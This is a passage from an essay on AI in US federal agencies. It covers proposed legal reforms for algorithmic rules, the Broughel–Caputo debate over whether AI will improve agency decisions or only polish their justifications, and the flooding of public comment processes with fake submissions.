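- A "material-model-change trigger" would identify updates that in effect amend a rule, so that the agency has to follow a formal process.
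- Under "deference to audit", courts would check that agencies had audited their AI against set standards, rather than defer to the agencies' expertise.

The second change would have been useful in New York, where the firehouse program stopped weighting places by their alarms although no official had decided that it should. The third offers less assurance that the goal is right, because an algorithm that predicted the cost of care could pass a test of accuracy and still put the wrong patients first. The dossier might reveal that mistake, but only if it stated the purpose of the prediction.

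*A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026) replies to an essay in which Caputo made a similar case. Broughel, an economist who studies regulation, objects that Caputo models what agencies can produce but leaves out their objective functions. If officials' incentives stay the same, he expects AI to make their justifications look better without improving their decisions. He also doubts that an agency's published reasoning is always the reasoning it used.

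Broughel also expects AI to make public comments a less useful source of information. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 programme offices, almost all said comments had led to some substantive changes in their rules. Writing an expert comment used to take knowledge and often a lawyer's time, so a good one suggested that its sender had a stake in the rule and useful information about it. Now that anyone can produce one with little effort, agencies may discount them all, and informed people will have less reason to write. Comments were being faked on a large scale before AI tools were available. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net-neutrality rules were fabricated.

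In a note published with the reply, Caputo accepts that agencies might perform "scrutability theater" and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks the incentives could change, because Congress, courts and the public could themselves use AI to examine agencies' decisions.

Broughel is right that a polished explanation may not be the real one. But Caputo's answer is still good when outsiders can test whether the published reasons support the decision. Suppose an agency says it chose a pollution limit because it saves the most lives for the money. A residents' group could use AI to search the agency's own tables and find a cheaper limit that saves as many lives. This would show that the agency's stated reason was wrong, though not why officials preferred the more expensive limit. The agency would have to respond only if a court or Congress could compel it to.

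An agency's expert staff could often spot such a mismatch before any outsider. Caputo notes that the federal government is cutting its expert workforce just as it adopts AI. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in the 2025 inventory, including 445 they designated as high-impact.
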